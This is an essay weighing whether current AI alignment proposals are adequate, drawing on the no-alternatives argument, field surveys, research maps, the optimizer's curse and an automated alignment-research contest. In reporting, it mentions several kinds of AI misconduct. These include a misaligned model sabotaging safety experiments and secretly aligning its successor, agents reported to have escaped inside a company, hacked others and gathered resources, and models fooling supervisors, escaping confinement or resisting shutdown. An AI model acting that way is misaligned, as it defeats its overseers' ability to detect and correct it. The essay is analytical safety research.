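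Leike is more hopeful, partly because he thinks people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves, only to build an AI system that matches them at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They could check its work because it would be at a human level. This is a more modest claim of privilege than Garriga-Alonso's, since existing methods only have to work on a human-level researcher, which would then work out how to align superintelligence. However, the automated researcher won't find a method for doing that if none exists.

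Later in 2026, other researchers challenged the optimists. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) agrees that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but judges that the improvement hasn't kept up with the rising stakes. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, by the company's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, disputes the premise that today's models are well aligned. Greenblatt blames careless grading in training, which rewards poor work on tasks that are hard to check, and reports that the usual remedies haven't fixed the problem. He doesn't accuse the models of pursuing hidden goals.

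In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many staff at the two companies doubted that their strongest internal models could be released safely. But the dispute is still open. When Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil debated the future of AI that month, one of their main disagreements was how much it matters that current AI systems mostly seem nice (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

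### How many chances do we get?

In a comment on Hubinger's essay, Garriga-Alonso says the first version of an alignment method doesn't have to be adequate, because he expects developers to improve it as they go. He compares this to engineers learning from a bridge collapse and building the next bridge better. He thinks AI developers can do the same because no single new model will suddenly be powerful enough to take over. New models need a lot of capital, improve slowly during training, and have so far been only somewhat better than their predecessors. Each aligned model can also help supervise the next.

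Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that this is wrong. Developers can practise on systems too weak to overpower humanity, but success with those systems doesn't show that a method will work on a stronger one. The first real test comes with the first system that could overpower humanity, and if the method fails, people may not survive to try again. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an institute statement that Yudkowsky co-wrote, points out how quickly AI can pass through the range of human ability. Within a year, AI went from never having beaten a professional at the board game Go to never losing to one. If general AI improves that quickly, developers will have little time to practise on systems close to the dangerous level.

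A small calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose each attempt at alignment has a 0.2 chance of working, and each failure has a chance *q* of being unrecoverable. If a failure is recoverable, developers try again. Their chance of eventually succeeding is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*q*).

| Chance that a failure is unrecoverable | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 |
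| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.20 |

Garriga-Alonso's view puts us near the top of the table, and Yudkowsky's puts us near the bottom. The method is equally good in every row, so improving it slightly might matter less than making failures easier to survive.

The top row is also too optimistic, because it assumes that every attempt has the same chance of working no matter how many have failed. Suppose instead that there is a 0.5 chance that no method would work, and that otherwise each attempt has a 0.4 chance of success. The first attempt still has a 0.2 chance of success, but even with unlimited harmless failures, the chance of eventual success can't rise above 0.5.

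Developers also have to notice their failures. In reply to Garriga-Alonso, Hubinger agrees that a single new model probably couldn't take over the world. He worries instead that a misaligned model will help to design its successor and secretly align it with its own goals. The model could do this through small acts of sabotage in safety research, such as reversing the result of an experiment, which would leave developers no visible failure to learn from. Garriga-Alonso thinks that developers would have plenty of time to examine such a model with the help of its predecessor, and that signs of sabotage would show up in its reasoning or internal activity.

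Each side can cite events from 2026. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe AI agents that got loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. They write that large groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and that OpenAI said little publicly until the end of July. Everyone survived, and developers now have a failure to study, as Garriga-Alonso would expect. But the agents had months to acquire resources, which is the behavior Hubinger feared training on long tasks would encourage. The episode also makes it harder to believe that cheating fades with each new release.

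Researchers who know this question well still disagree strongly about it. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky told Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate as an alignment method, in August 2026 that he expected current human institutions to be unable to align superintelligence. Irving raised his hand high, which under the system they had agreed on meant that he strongly disagreed.

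### The luck of pretraining

Part of the optimists' evidence is that AI models came to understand human values, which was a surprise. Transformer recalls that in 2019 leading researchers, including Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun, debated whether anyone could get AI to do this. The most impressive systems of the time learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself, and nobody knew how to teach such a system what people care about. Models gained this understanding after developers began training them on huge amounts of human writing.

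At least one person had listed this possibility early on, so the earlier lists were not necessarily incomplete. *Alignment By Default*, a forum post from 2020, asks whether a powerful enough system might learn human values just by learning to predict its data. The author gave about a 10 per cent chance that AI would turn out aligned in this way, and thought it might be more likely to work than many fancier proposals. The idea hasn't yet succeeded in the sense that matters here, because a system can understand human values well without acting on them.

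In 2019, researchers lacked knowledge of how people would build advanced AI more than they lacked a method. Their background beliefs about this led them to concentrate on problems that later turned out to be less pressing. Psillos thinks background knowledge improves a list by narrowing it, but here it misled researchers, much as the wave theory misled physicists about light quanta. Pretraining then improved the prospects of several methods at once. For instance, training a model to follow written principles works much better if the model has already learned what "harmless" means. In the four-proposal example, this is like moving to a column where every proposal's odds are higher, without adding a row.

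Luck can help rescue a field, and to some extent it has already helped alignment. Developers adopted pretraining because it made models more capable, and the benefits for alignment were mostly a by-product. This is little evidence of whether alignment researchers are good at thinking of methods that work, but it does show that they can be badly wrong about what future AI systems will be like. The next surprise could make alignment harder. If developers shift from imitating human text to extensive training on long tasks, they may lose some of the alignment benefits of pretraining.

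Some researchers are openly counting on a method nobody has thought of yet. Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, believes no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, as Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano*. He hopes AI systems will find a solution while rapidly improving AI. Together, the current approaches could still have a better than even chance, but his hope rests mainly on the catch-all.

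That is more promising than waiting for another accident, since people can direct AI systems to search for a method. They would still have to judge what the systems found. A commenter on Leike's essay argues that human scientists correct each other's mistakes because different groups make different ones, whereas automated researchers built on one model, or a few similar ones, would tend to make the same mistakes. If the systems checking a method share a blind spot with the systems that proposed it, they could all miss the error, and the people in charge would have to catch it themselves.

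## What it shows that nobody has found a better proposal

People sometimes defend a proposal by pointing out that many clever people have looked for a better one and found none. If that were good evidence that the list of proposals isn't missing much, it would partly answer van Fraassen.

String theory's characteristic effects probably appear only at energies far beyond any present experiment. Some physicists trust the theory anyway, partly because long searches for another theory that could do the same job have failed. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) works out the conditions under which a failed search supports a theory. Despite its name, the argument assumes only that nobody has found an alternative, not that none exists.

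### How a failed search can support a theory

The argument concerns a theory that may or may not be "empirically adequate", meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. The theory has an unknown number of alternatives, including any that nobody has thought of. An alternative must meet the same theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make different predictions about future experiments. Whether scientists find one depends partly on how many there are and partly on what Dawid and colleagues call difficulty, which covers the problem itself, the scientists' ability and their resources.

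A failed search for alternatives to string theory supports the theory only indirectly, because string theory makes no predictions about what physicists will think of. If there are few alternatives, a search is more likely to fail, and the theory scientists already have is more likely to be right. So the failure is evidence that there are few alternatives, which is evidence for the theory.

Dawid and colleagues turn this into a theorem with five assumptions:

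- Once we know how many alternatives exist, learning whether scientists have found one tells us nothing more about the theory.
- The number of alternatives is independent of the difficulty.
- More alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and more difficulty never makes it less likely.
- More alternatives never make the theory more likely to be adequate.
- We are unsure between at least two numbers of alternatives, and the smaller number makes both a failed search and the theory's adequacy more likely.

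Under these assumptions, a failed search always raises the probability that the theory is adequate. This holds even for someone who suspects there are infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain.

Suppose a theory has a 0.2 chance of having no rivals and a 0.8 chance of having four. If it has none, it must be true. If it has four, one of the five theories is true and we can't tell which, so the original theory has a 0.2 chance of being true. Its overall chance of being true is (0.2 × 1) + (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.36.

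Suppose scientists now search for rivals, and that if there are four, they have a 0.3 chance of missing them all. They are certain to find none if there are none, so their overall chance of finding none is (0.2 × 1) + (0.8 × 0.3) = 0.44. If they find none, the chance that there are no rivals rises from 0.2 to 0.2 / 0.44, or about 0.45. The theory's chance of being true rises to about 0.56, and the expected number of rivals falls from 3.2 to about 2.2.

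How much the failure is worth depends on how good the search was.

| Chance of missing all four rivals | Theory's chance of being true after a failed search |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.36 |

In the bottom row, the problem is so hard that the search would fail either way, so its failure doesn't change the theory's probability. In practice, we often don't know which row we are in. Suppose it is equally likely that scientists would certainly miss the rivals and that they would miss them with probability 0.3. After a failed search, the theory's probability rises only from 0.36 to 0.42, while the probability that the problem is too hard for them rises from 0.5 to 0.69. Dawid and colleagues concede that a failed search may support "this is too complicated for our current science" more than it supports the theory, and they have no general result that rules this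 out.

### Objections from philosophers of science

Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, thinks the argument assumes what it sets out to prove, and asks why a theory's probability should depend on how many rivals it has. Dawid and colleagues reason that scientists have no perfectly reliable way to pick out the true theory when false ones also fit the data, so they have a better chance when there are fewer to pick from. Van Basshuysen replies that scientists hold a theory for reasons rather than picking it at random, and it isn't obvious why those reasons should count for less if the theory has a million unknown rivals instead of a hundred. Giving every candidate an equal share of the probability, as the example above does, would make the number of rivals matter, but it would also mean treating a theory that people have worked out and argued for as no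 more likely than hypotheses nobody has ever described.

Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample. In it, ten mutually exclusive hypotheses each have a probability of 0.1. A background hypothesis is true if any of the first five is true, so its probability is 0.5. New evidence then rules out the first hypothesis, which lowers the probability of the background hypothesis to about 0.44. Van Basshuysen argues that this drop should count against the second to fifth hypotheses, leaving each slightly below 0.1 even though it has one fewer rival.

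This counts the same information twice. The background hypothesis became less likely only because it lost one of the five ways in which it could be true. Once we account for that, each of the nine remaining hypotheses has a probability of about 0.11, and no further adjustment is needed. But van Basshuysen is right that "the probability of a theory, given that it has *k* alternatives" is underspecified. We always learn in some particular way that there are few alternatives, and what we learn may also affect the theory's probability in other ways.

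The assumption that difficulty is independent of the number of alternatives also looks doubtful, since a harder problem may well have fewer solutions. Herzberg's *A note on “The no alternatives argument”* (2014) proves a more general version of the theorem without that assumption.

A more damaging criticism is that the support may be tiny. The theorem guarantees only that the theory's probability goes up. If the chance of there being no rivals in the example had started at 0.01 instead of 0.2, the same failed search would have raised the theory's chance from about 0.21 to 0.23. *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument* (Menon, 2019) concludes that the formal argument can't serve Dawid's purpose, because physicists who can't test a theory need more than negligible support. Menon thinks the support becomes significant only if we choose implausible starting probabilities. *Does the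 No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (Dawid, 2021) replies that the required probabilities are reasonable in a successful research field.

In their original paper, Dawid and colleagues suggest estimating the number of alternatives from a field's record of success. If a theory resembles earlier ones that went on to make correct predictions, there are probably few alternatives in that area, since otherwise scientists would have been lucky to keep finding the right one. Particle physics had a record like this. From the 1980s, physicists were confident in the Higgs mechanism, which explains how elementary particles get their mass, because they could find no other way to account for the data. Their confidence didn't extend to any particular model of the mechanism. Experiments at the Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson in 2012.

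Dawid and colleagues warn that philosophy has no such record, because nobody tests philosophical theories by experiment, so we can't say how strongly a failed search for alternatives supports a theory there. Alignment falls somewhere between philosophy and experimental science. Researchers can test their methods on today's models, but they have no results for the systems that worry them most.

### Why a shortage of plans is different

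Dawid and colleagues wrote about theories. If we extend their argument to alignment proposals, the problematic assumption is that more alternatives never make our proposal more likely to succeed.

In the example, a theory with no rivals had to be true because something must explain the data, but a plan with no rivals could still fail because there may be no plan that works. Climbers who can find only one possible route up a mountain have no more reason than before to think it reaches the top, and arguably less, since the lack of other routes suggests that the mountain is hard to climb. If they had found five promising routes, they might reasonably have concluded that the mountain was fairly easy and become more confident in each route.

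Suppose, in the earlier example, that our plan has a 0.4 chance of working if there are four other promising plans, because that would suggest a forgiving problem, but only a 0.1 chance if there are none. Before anyone searches, its chance of working is 0.34. If a search with the same 0.3 chance of missing all four finds nothing, that chance falls to about 0.26. The failed search lowers the expected number of rivals exactly as before, but now having fewer rivals is evidence against our plan working.

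Other numbers could reverse the result. Someone might think that rival plans are scarce because the leading plan uses the only feature of AI systems that makes alignment possible, in which case its lack of rivals needn't count against it. So we need a view about why rivals are scarce before we can tell whether their scarcity counts for or against the leading plan. Dawid and colleagues don't need one, because in science the existence of a true answer settles that question.

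*How hard a problem is alignment*, a forum essay, attributes much of the disagreement among alignment experts to their different guesses about how hard the problem is. It discusses a diagram by Chris Olah of Anthropic with five levels of difficulty, including one comparable to the Apollo programme and one at which alignment is impossible. A shortage of plans should worry anyone who thinks alignment might be impossible. The original argument would need little change for someone who already knew that a good plan existed, as we know that a published puzzle has a solution.

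If researchers have looked hard for a better proposal than Scientist AI and found none, that supports the claim that Scientist AI is the best of all possible proposals, including those nobody has written down. But even the best possible proposal might be inadequate.

### What researchers think of their own search

Alignment doesn't strictly satisfy the premise of the no-alternatives argument, because researchers have found dozens of alternatives. At most, one can claim that nobody has found a clearly better one. Even that is weak evidence if the search would probably have missed a better proposal.

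In early 2024, AE Studio, a company that works on neglected approaches to alignment, asked researchers about this. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports answers from about 125 people, almost all of whom the company recruited through forum posts. About 18 per cent said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, and roughly 40 per cent had been involved in the field for at least two years. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

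When the survey asked whether existing research was likely to solve alignment before AGI arrives, the most common answer was "somewhat disagree". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) Respondents also generally didn't think current research covered the plausible approaches well. They were most enthusiastic about interpretability and about evaluations, which test what models can and will do. They were less enthusiastic about getting AI to solve the problem, and least enthusiastic about theoretical work, which included provably safe designs.

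The respondents predicted one another's preferences accurately. Berg and colleagues call evaluations and interpretability "something of a local optimum" and suspect that both are popular because they offer quick, measurable and prestigious results. If that's right, researchers keep searching the same areas, and their failure to find a better proposal elsewhere is weak evidence that none exists there. We would then be near the row in the table above where the search has a 0.9 chance of missing every rival.

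AE Studio's business is neglected approaches, so it has a stake in the survey's finding that the field has neglected some, a stake the company acknowledges. The sample may also include people at the edge of the field. AE Studio gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent, which *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* defines as a researcher with current grant funding. The donations came to $3,720, which implies that about 93 people qualified. Respondents could only judge coverage against the approaches they could imagine, so they could have shared a blind spot even if they had all agreed that coverage was excellent.

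The survey also records opinion from early 2024. AE Studio still says on its website that under 10 per cent of alignment researchers expect current methods to succeed in time. Even if that figure was right in 2024, Transformer's reporting on the more recent optimists suggests that it may now be too low.

Later surveys haven't settled the matter, because they covered other questions. In February 2026, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) collected answers from 59 people at a summit on existential risk about the size of the risk, when AGI would arrive and how to allocate resources. Respondents could name up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, and only 15 per cent chose technical safety research, which came tenth of fourteen. That could mean respondents thought the search for methods was going well, or that they had more hope for policy. The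 organisers report that attendees were still debating how well alignment was going, and whether automated alignment research was "a genuine strategy or merely a hope". A commenter objected that the people invited represented only about 30 per cent of thinking on the subject.

*What is the alignment community thinking*, a set of polls by CaML, a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, bears on the 2024 preferences. In the open poll, 84 per cent agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, but a separate panel of 14 researchers was much more divided. Both samples are small and unrepresentative, and neither is the group that AE Studio surveyed. Still, the result suggests that researchers can be enthusiastic about working on a method without expecting it to work against the systems they fear most.

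### What the maps of the field show

A more direct approach is to list what researchers have tried, as the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety does every year. The 2025 edition covers about 70 research agendas and roughly 800 links, mostly to papers and forum posts. For each agenda, the reviewers guessed which problems it would help with if it succeeded, using a 2023 list of problems by David Dalrymple, the programme director whose estimate of extinction risk fell sharply in 2026. The review's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) gives the totals.

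| Problem | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence can fool its human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence can hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| Advanced agents tend to seek resources and self-preservation whatever their goals | 8 |
| A confined AI system might escape | 8 |
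| Agents with goals have reasons to resist correction and shutdown | 6 |
| Efforts to prevent a catastrophe should be fair to everyone | 4 |
| Humanlike minds aren't necessarily safe | 3 |
| People can't negotiate with a superintelligence as equals | 3 |
| Somebody else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Preventing a catastrophe may itself take dangerous capabilities | 1 |
| The necessary plans may be too complex for people to understand | 0 |

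An agenda can appear under several problems, so the counts add up to 128. The top three problems account for 79 of the 128, or about 62 per cent. Only six agendas address corrigibility, the problem of building an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down, even though many of the other methods assume that people will be able to fix their mistakes.

The gaps depend on how the reviewers sorted the agendas, though. Debate is meant to help people judge claims they couldn't check themselves, so another team might have listed it under the last problem and changed the zero to a one. The list of problems is also one person's, and the review describes it as reflecting a particular view of the field. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026) divides much of the same work by stage of development, with separate headings for specifying what a system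 should do, building it and verifying that it works. Sorting the agendas under those headings would show different gaps.

The counts also don't measure effort. The reviewers define an agenda loosely, by similar methods, similar aims or simply the people involved. The review counts "iterative alignment", the routine work of adjusting models by training on their outputs, as one agenda and estimates that more than 500 people do it. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* describes another, the search for good ideas that others have overlooked. That agenda has an estimated 15 full-time staff.

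Dawid and colleagues face the same difficulty in deciding what counts as a separate theory. They leave it to scientists, because their theorem holds however scientists distinguish theories. But the number 70 is less reassuring, because the reviewers split and merged many agendas while they were writing and could have ended with 40 or 120.

### What the maps leave out

According to its *Methodology*, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety used only public information and mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", the kind that people can already write papers about. It therefore leaves out private research at AI companies and many half-formed ideas. The *Methodology* warns that a paper or researcher's absence from the review is not strong evidence about their relevance.

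Earlier editions missed things too. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) left out a researcher's work on the social instincts behind human morality, which the 2023 edition had included. The reviewers restored it after the researcher pointed out the omission in a comment. The number of links in the review rose from about 300 in 2024 to about 800 in 2025. The reviewers estimate that the field is growing by about 20 per cent a year, so most of the increase probably came from a more thorough search.

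We could estimate how much work the maps still miss with a method biologists use to count the fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second. Suppose two teams mapped alignment research independently, one listing 70 agendas and the other 60, with 50 on both lists. The second team would have found 50 of the first team's 70. If it found the same share of all agendas, there would be about 84 in total. The two lists cover 80 between them, so both teams would have missed about four. But the teams would probably read the same forums and ask the same people, so their lists would overlap more than independent ones and the estimate would be too low.

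Even a perfect version of this method would count only approaches that somebody is already working on, so it would miss any idea that nobody has had yet. Even if the number of agendas doubled, that alone wouldn't show whether any of them was adequate. Automated researchers might find ideas that people haven't, if they don't all settle on the same few methods.

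## How proposals are ranked, and why the winner tends to be overestimated

Whether or not the list of proposals is complete, people still have to compare the ones on it. An early attempt to do this systematically is Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Hubinger, who was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that most earlier work looked at one proposal at a time and concentrated on whether its training objective was a good one. He asked four questions about every proposal:

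- Outer alignment: if a model really pursued the objective that developers train it on, would we like that model?
- Inner alignment: how can the training guarantee that the model pursues that objective and not some other one?
- Training competitiveness: could developers with a reasonable lead over their rivals afford to train a system this way without losing the lead?
- Performance competitiveness: could the finished system do the jobs people want advanced AI for?

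One proposal would train agents by trial and error in a simulated world where honesty and cooperation are rewarded, roughly as evolution made humans cooperative. People would then inspect the agents with transparency tools, which partly reveal what happens inside a model. On outer alignment, Hubinger worries that the agents might follow instructions only to get resources, or might cooperate with one another but not with us. On inner alignment, he thinks inspection could plausibly catch a model that had learned a slightly wrong goal, but probably not one that was trying to fool the inspectors. Training in such a complicated world could be very expensive, though that wouldn't matter if no cheaper method produced powerful systems. He also doubts that it would be easy to build a world where agents learn to do everything people want from AI.

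Iterated amplification has different weaknesses. The model learns to imitate a person who has the model's help, so perfect training would produce something like an enormous tree of people consulting one another. Outer alignment depends on what those people do. If hard problems require flashes of insight that such a tree can't reproduce, the system won't perform well enough.

Hubinger doesn't add up the answers or name a winner. He ordered the proposals for teaching purposes and expected many more to appear. The paper came out two and a half years before ChatGPT, and five of its 11 proposals are versions of amplification. The list is now mainly of historical interest, though the four questions have held up better.

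### Better than the rest, or good enough?

The two competitiveness criteria let us rank methods by the resources they require and the capability of the systems they produce. To decide whether a method passes or fails, we also need to know how long the developer's lead is or which jobs the system has to do. For example, a safety method that adds four months to training passes if the developer is six months ahead, but fails if a rival cuts that lead to three months.

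Outer and inner alignment are questions about the system itself, so a proposal could pass or fail on them without being compared to others. In practice, arguments about them often support only a ranking. Hubinger thinks that checking for deception after training may be too late, because a deceptive model could hide it, so the checks probably need to be part of training. One version of amplification does this by training the model directly to lower its overseer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. That is a reason to prefer it to the version in which the overseer only checks from time to time, but it doesn't establish whether either version would produce an honest model.

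It is fairly easy to set a pass mark for time and money, but people can usually only rank proposals on alignment, where we most need a pass mark.

Hubinger considers all four criteria necessary, so an average score is misleading. Suppose proposal A has a 0.9 chance of meeting each of three criteria and a 0.3 chance of meeting the fourth, while proposal B has a 0.7 chance of meeting each. Ranking by the average would put A first, with 0.75 against 0.70. But if the criteria are independent, A has a 0.22 chance of meeting all four and B has a 0.24 chance, so B is the better choice, though either proposal would probably fail at least one criterion.

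### The optimizer's curse

Suppose several builders bid for a contract, and each makes an honest estimate of the cost. The lowest bidder wins, but is more likely than the others to have underestimated the cost, and so may well lose money. This is called the winner's curse. In 2006 James Smith and Robert Winkler described a close relative, the optimizer's curse. If someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if the errors in the individual estimates average out to zero. This is because an option can rank first by being good or through a favourable error in its estimate, and picking the highest estimate selects for both.

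In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero. The estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them fall within 1 of the truth. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so a person who picks that option overestimates its value by an average of 0.85. With thirty such options, the highest estimate averages about 2, according to a textbook passage that lukeprog quotes in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

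The winner is overestimated less when the options differ in true value. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the original paper gives results for three options at different distances from one another. The table shows distances and overestimates in standard deviations of the error.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
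| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

A mistake in their simulation made the original figures too low. For a gap of 1, they reported an overestimate of 0.22 instead of 0.54.

With a gap of 1, people pick the best option almost three times in four and still overestimate it by more than half a standard deviation. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the curse consists in expecting too much from decisions, not in making bad ones. Anyone who wants to know whether the chosen alignment proposal will work has to account for the curse, but someone who only wants to know which proposal to back can ignore it if all the estimates are about equally reliable.

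Alignment is probably near the top of the table. Well-informed researchers disagree strongly about how good the main proposals are, which suggests that the errors in their estimates are large compared with the real differences between the proposals.

The curse also affects plans to decide later. Suppose we don't know what kind of AI system will turn out to be dangerous, and we intend to use whichever method looks best once we find out. If we value this plan by taking the top estimate for each kind of system and averaging them, the result will be too high, as the statistics post shows. Every number in the average is the highest of several estimates and so tends to be too high, which means the errors don't cancel.

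### Correcting the winner's score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what we would have expected before making it. titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, explains the procedure for charities. We start with a prior mean, our guess about a typical option, and pull each estimate towards it:

corrected value = *α* × estimate + (1 − *α*) × prior mean

*α* = 1 / (1 + (spread of the errors / spread of the true values)²)

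The spreads are standard deviations. If the errors are tiny, *α* is close to 1 and we keep the estimate almost unchanged. If they are huge, *α* is close to 0 and we learn almost nothing from the estimate.

Suppose we could score alignment proposals on a single scale, where a proposal needs a true value of at least 1 to be adequate. The typical proposal has a true value of 0, and the true values have a standard deviation of 1. Our estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 2, so *α* is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. If the leading proposal has an estimate of 3, its corrected value is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which is below the 1 it needs to be adequate.

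If the values and errors follow bell curves, there is about a 33 per cent chance that the proposal's true value is above 1. Taking the estimate at face value and allowing only for its error would give 84 per cent. The evaluation was still useful, since a typical proposal has only a 16 per cent chance. The correction divides every proposal's score by five, which leaves the ranking unchanged, but the winner, which seemed to pass comfortably, now probably fails.

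Comparing more proposals produces a better winner on average, but the winner's score also overestimates its true value by more. With the same spreads, the best-looking of three proposals has an average estimate of about 1.9 and an average true value of about 0.4. For the best-looking of thirty, these averages are about 4.6 and 0.9. Even the winner out of thirty falls short on average.

When some estimates are more reliable than others, the correction can also change the ranking. Suppose a rival proposal scores 1.5, half the leader's score, but the errors for proposals of its kind have a standard deviation of 0.5. Then *α* is 0.8 and the corrected value is 1.2, which makes the rival the better bet.

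titotal simulated this situation with 15 "grounded" charities and 15 "speculative" ones. The two groups were equally good on average, but the errors for the speculative charities were four times as large. Picking the highest estimate meant picking a speculative charity 93 per cent of the time, and this was usually a mistake. Simply ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives. With the correction, the simulated donor chose a grounded charity about 90 per cent of the time and made the right choice between the two groups about 75 per cent of the time.

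An untried alignment proposal that might solve the whole problem looks much like a speculative charity, but that alone is no reason to dismiss it. How much to discount its estimated value depends on how large the errors in such estimates are relative to how much the proposals' true value varies. If the errors are twice as large for untried proposals as for tried ones, but their true value also varies twice as much, they need no extra discount. A method with a long record on today's models may also be just as speculative as an untried one when we estimate how well it will work on a superintelligence.

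The correction is hard to apply even to charities, because nobody observes the true values, so nobody knows either spread. Partly for this reason, GiveWell, an organisation that ranks charities, doesn't explicitly correct for the curse. It does discount some weak evidence heavily. For example, it multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13 because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment. titotal isn't fully convinced that this is enough, since GiveWell seems to judge each programme separately without allowing for the fact that it then picks the best ones.

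For alignment, the prior mean is also a guess, because there are no finished cases to estimate it from. A commenter on lukeprog's post objects that adjusted estimates are only more estimates, open to the same doubts. That is a fair objection to the size of any particular correction, but we can be much more confident that the correction should be downward. The estimate for a top-ranked proposal is almost always higher than we would have expected for a typical proposal.

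Errors may also be correlated. As titotal notes, this makes the curse smaller, because a mistake that raises every estimate equally doesn't help any one option win. But the winner's estimate is still too high. If every proposal is scored on the assumption that people can recognise good work by a superhuman system, and they can't, then all the scores are too high and correcting for selection won't fix them.

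One remedy is to test the winner again on evidence that played no part in the choice, which doesn't require anyone to guess the spreads. If the winner was chosen by luck, that luck shouldn't carry over to the new test.

### A contest with 1,601 entries

A large study from Anthropic's fellowship programme used this remedy. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents compete to find training methods for ten failures that benchmarks can measure:

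- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- jailbreaks
- prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote a short paper describing a method, used the method to train a small open model for about half an hour, got a score and tried again. Agents could build on each other's results, but they weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model. Altogether, they proposed 1,601 methods.

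On each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the model's score before this training, and the optimum is a perfect score of 1. A method that raises a model from a baseline of 0.6 to 0.7 closes a quarter of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the fractions closed. A method that left any benchmark at its baseline therefore scored zero overall, which avoids the problem with averages described above.

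Methods also had to pass a check that they hadn't damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. This pass mark was lenient, because it disqualified a method only if the evidence of damage was statistically clear, which in practice took a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods passed even though they made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points.

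The winners held up well on new tests, so they didn't win by luck alone. For every failure, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Finally, an AI auditor called Petri, whose scores had played no part in choosing these methods, invented new scenarios and tried to provoke the bad behaviour in conversation. The methods still beat the untrained models on almost every failure and length of conversation.

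A method can make a real improvement and still leave most of the gap open, as the winning method for sycophancy did with a score of 26 per cent. The closed fraction shows this because it measures the distance to a perfect score as well as the distance from the starting point. The benchmarks don't establish how much of the gap a method has to close before a model is safe to use, so that has to be decided separately.

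A higher rank also did not always mean a safer model. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ran the audit on methods from different parts of the ranking. Petri's scale runs from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

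On deception, the winner did no better than a method from the middle of the ranking, and the method near the bottom did worse than no training. Either the optimizer's curse or benchmarks that stop tracking the behaviour once scores get high would produce this pattern. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, so they leave the cause open.

Another experiment shows why the held-out tests were necessary. A team of agents tried to improve a model's score on a single prompt-injection benchmark, and its best method closed 71 per cent of the gap. On two other benchmarks, the same method closed 2 per cent and minus 12 per cent of the gap, so the training made the model worse on the second.

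### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had all worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop each idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

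On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The agents' method was still the best available for those three, but outscoring alternatives that all scored zero is little evidence of how good the method is.

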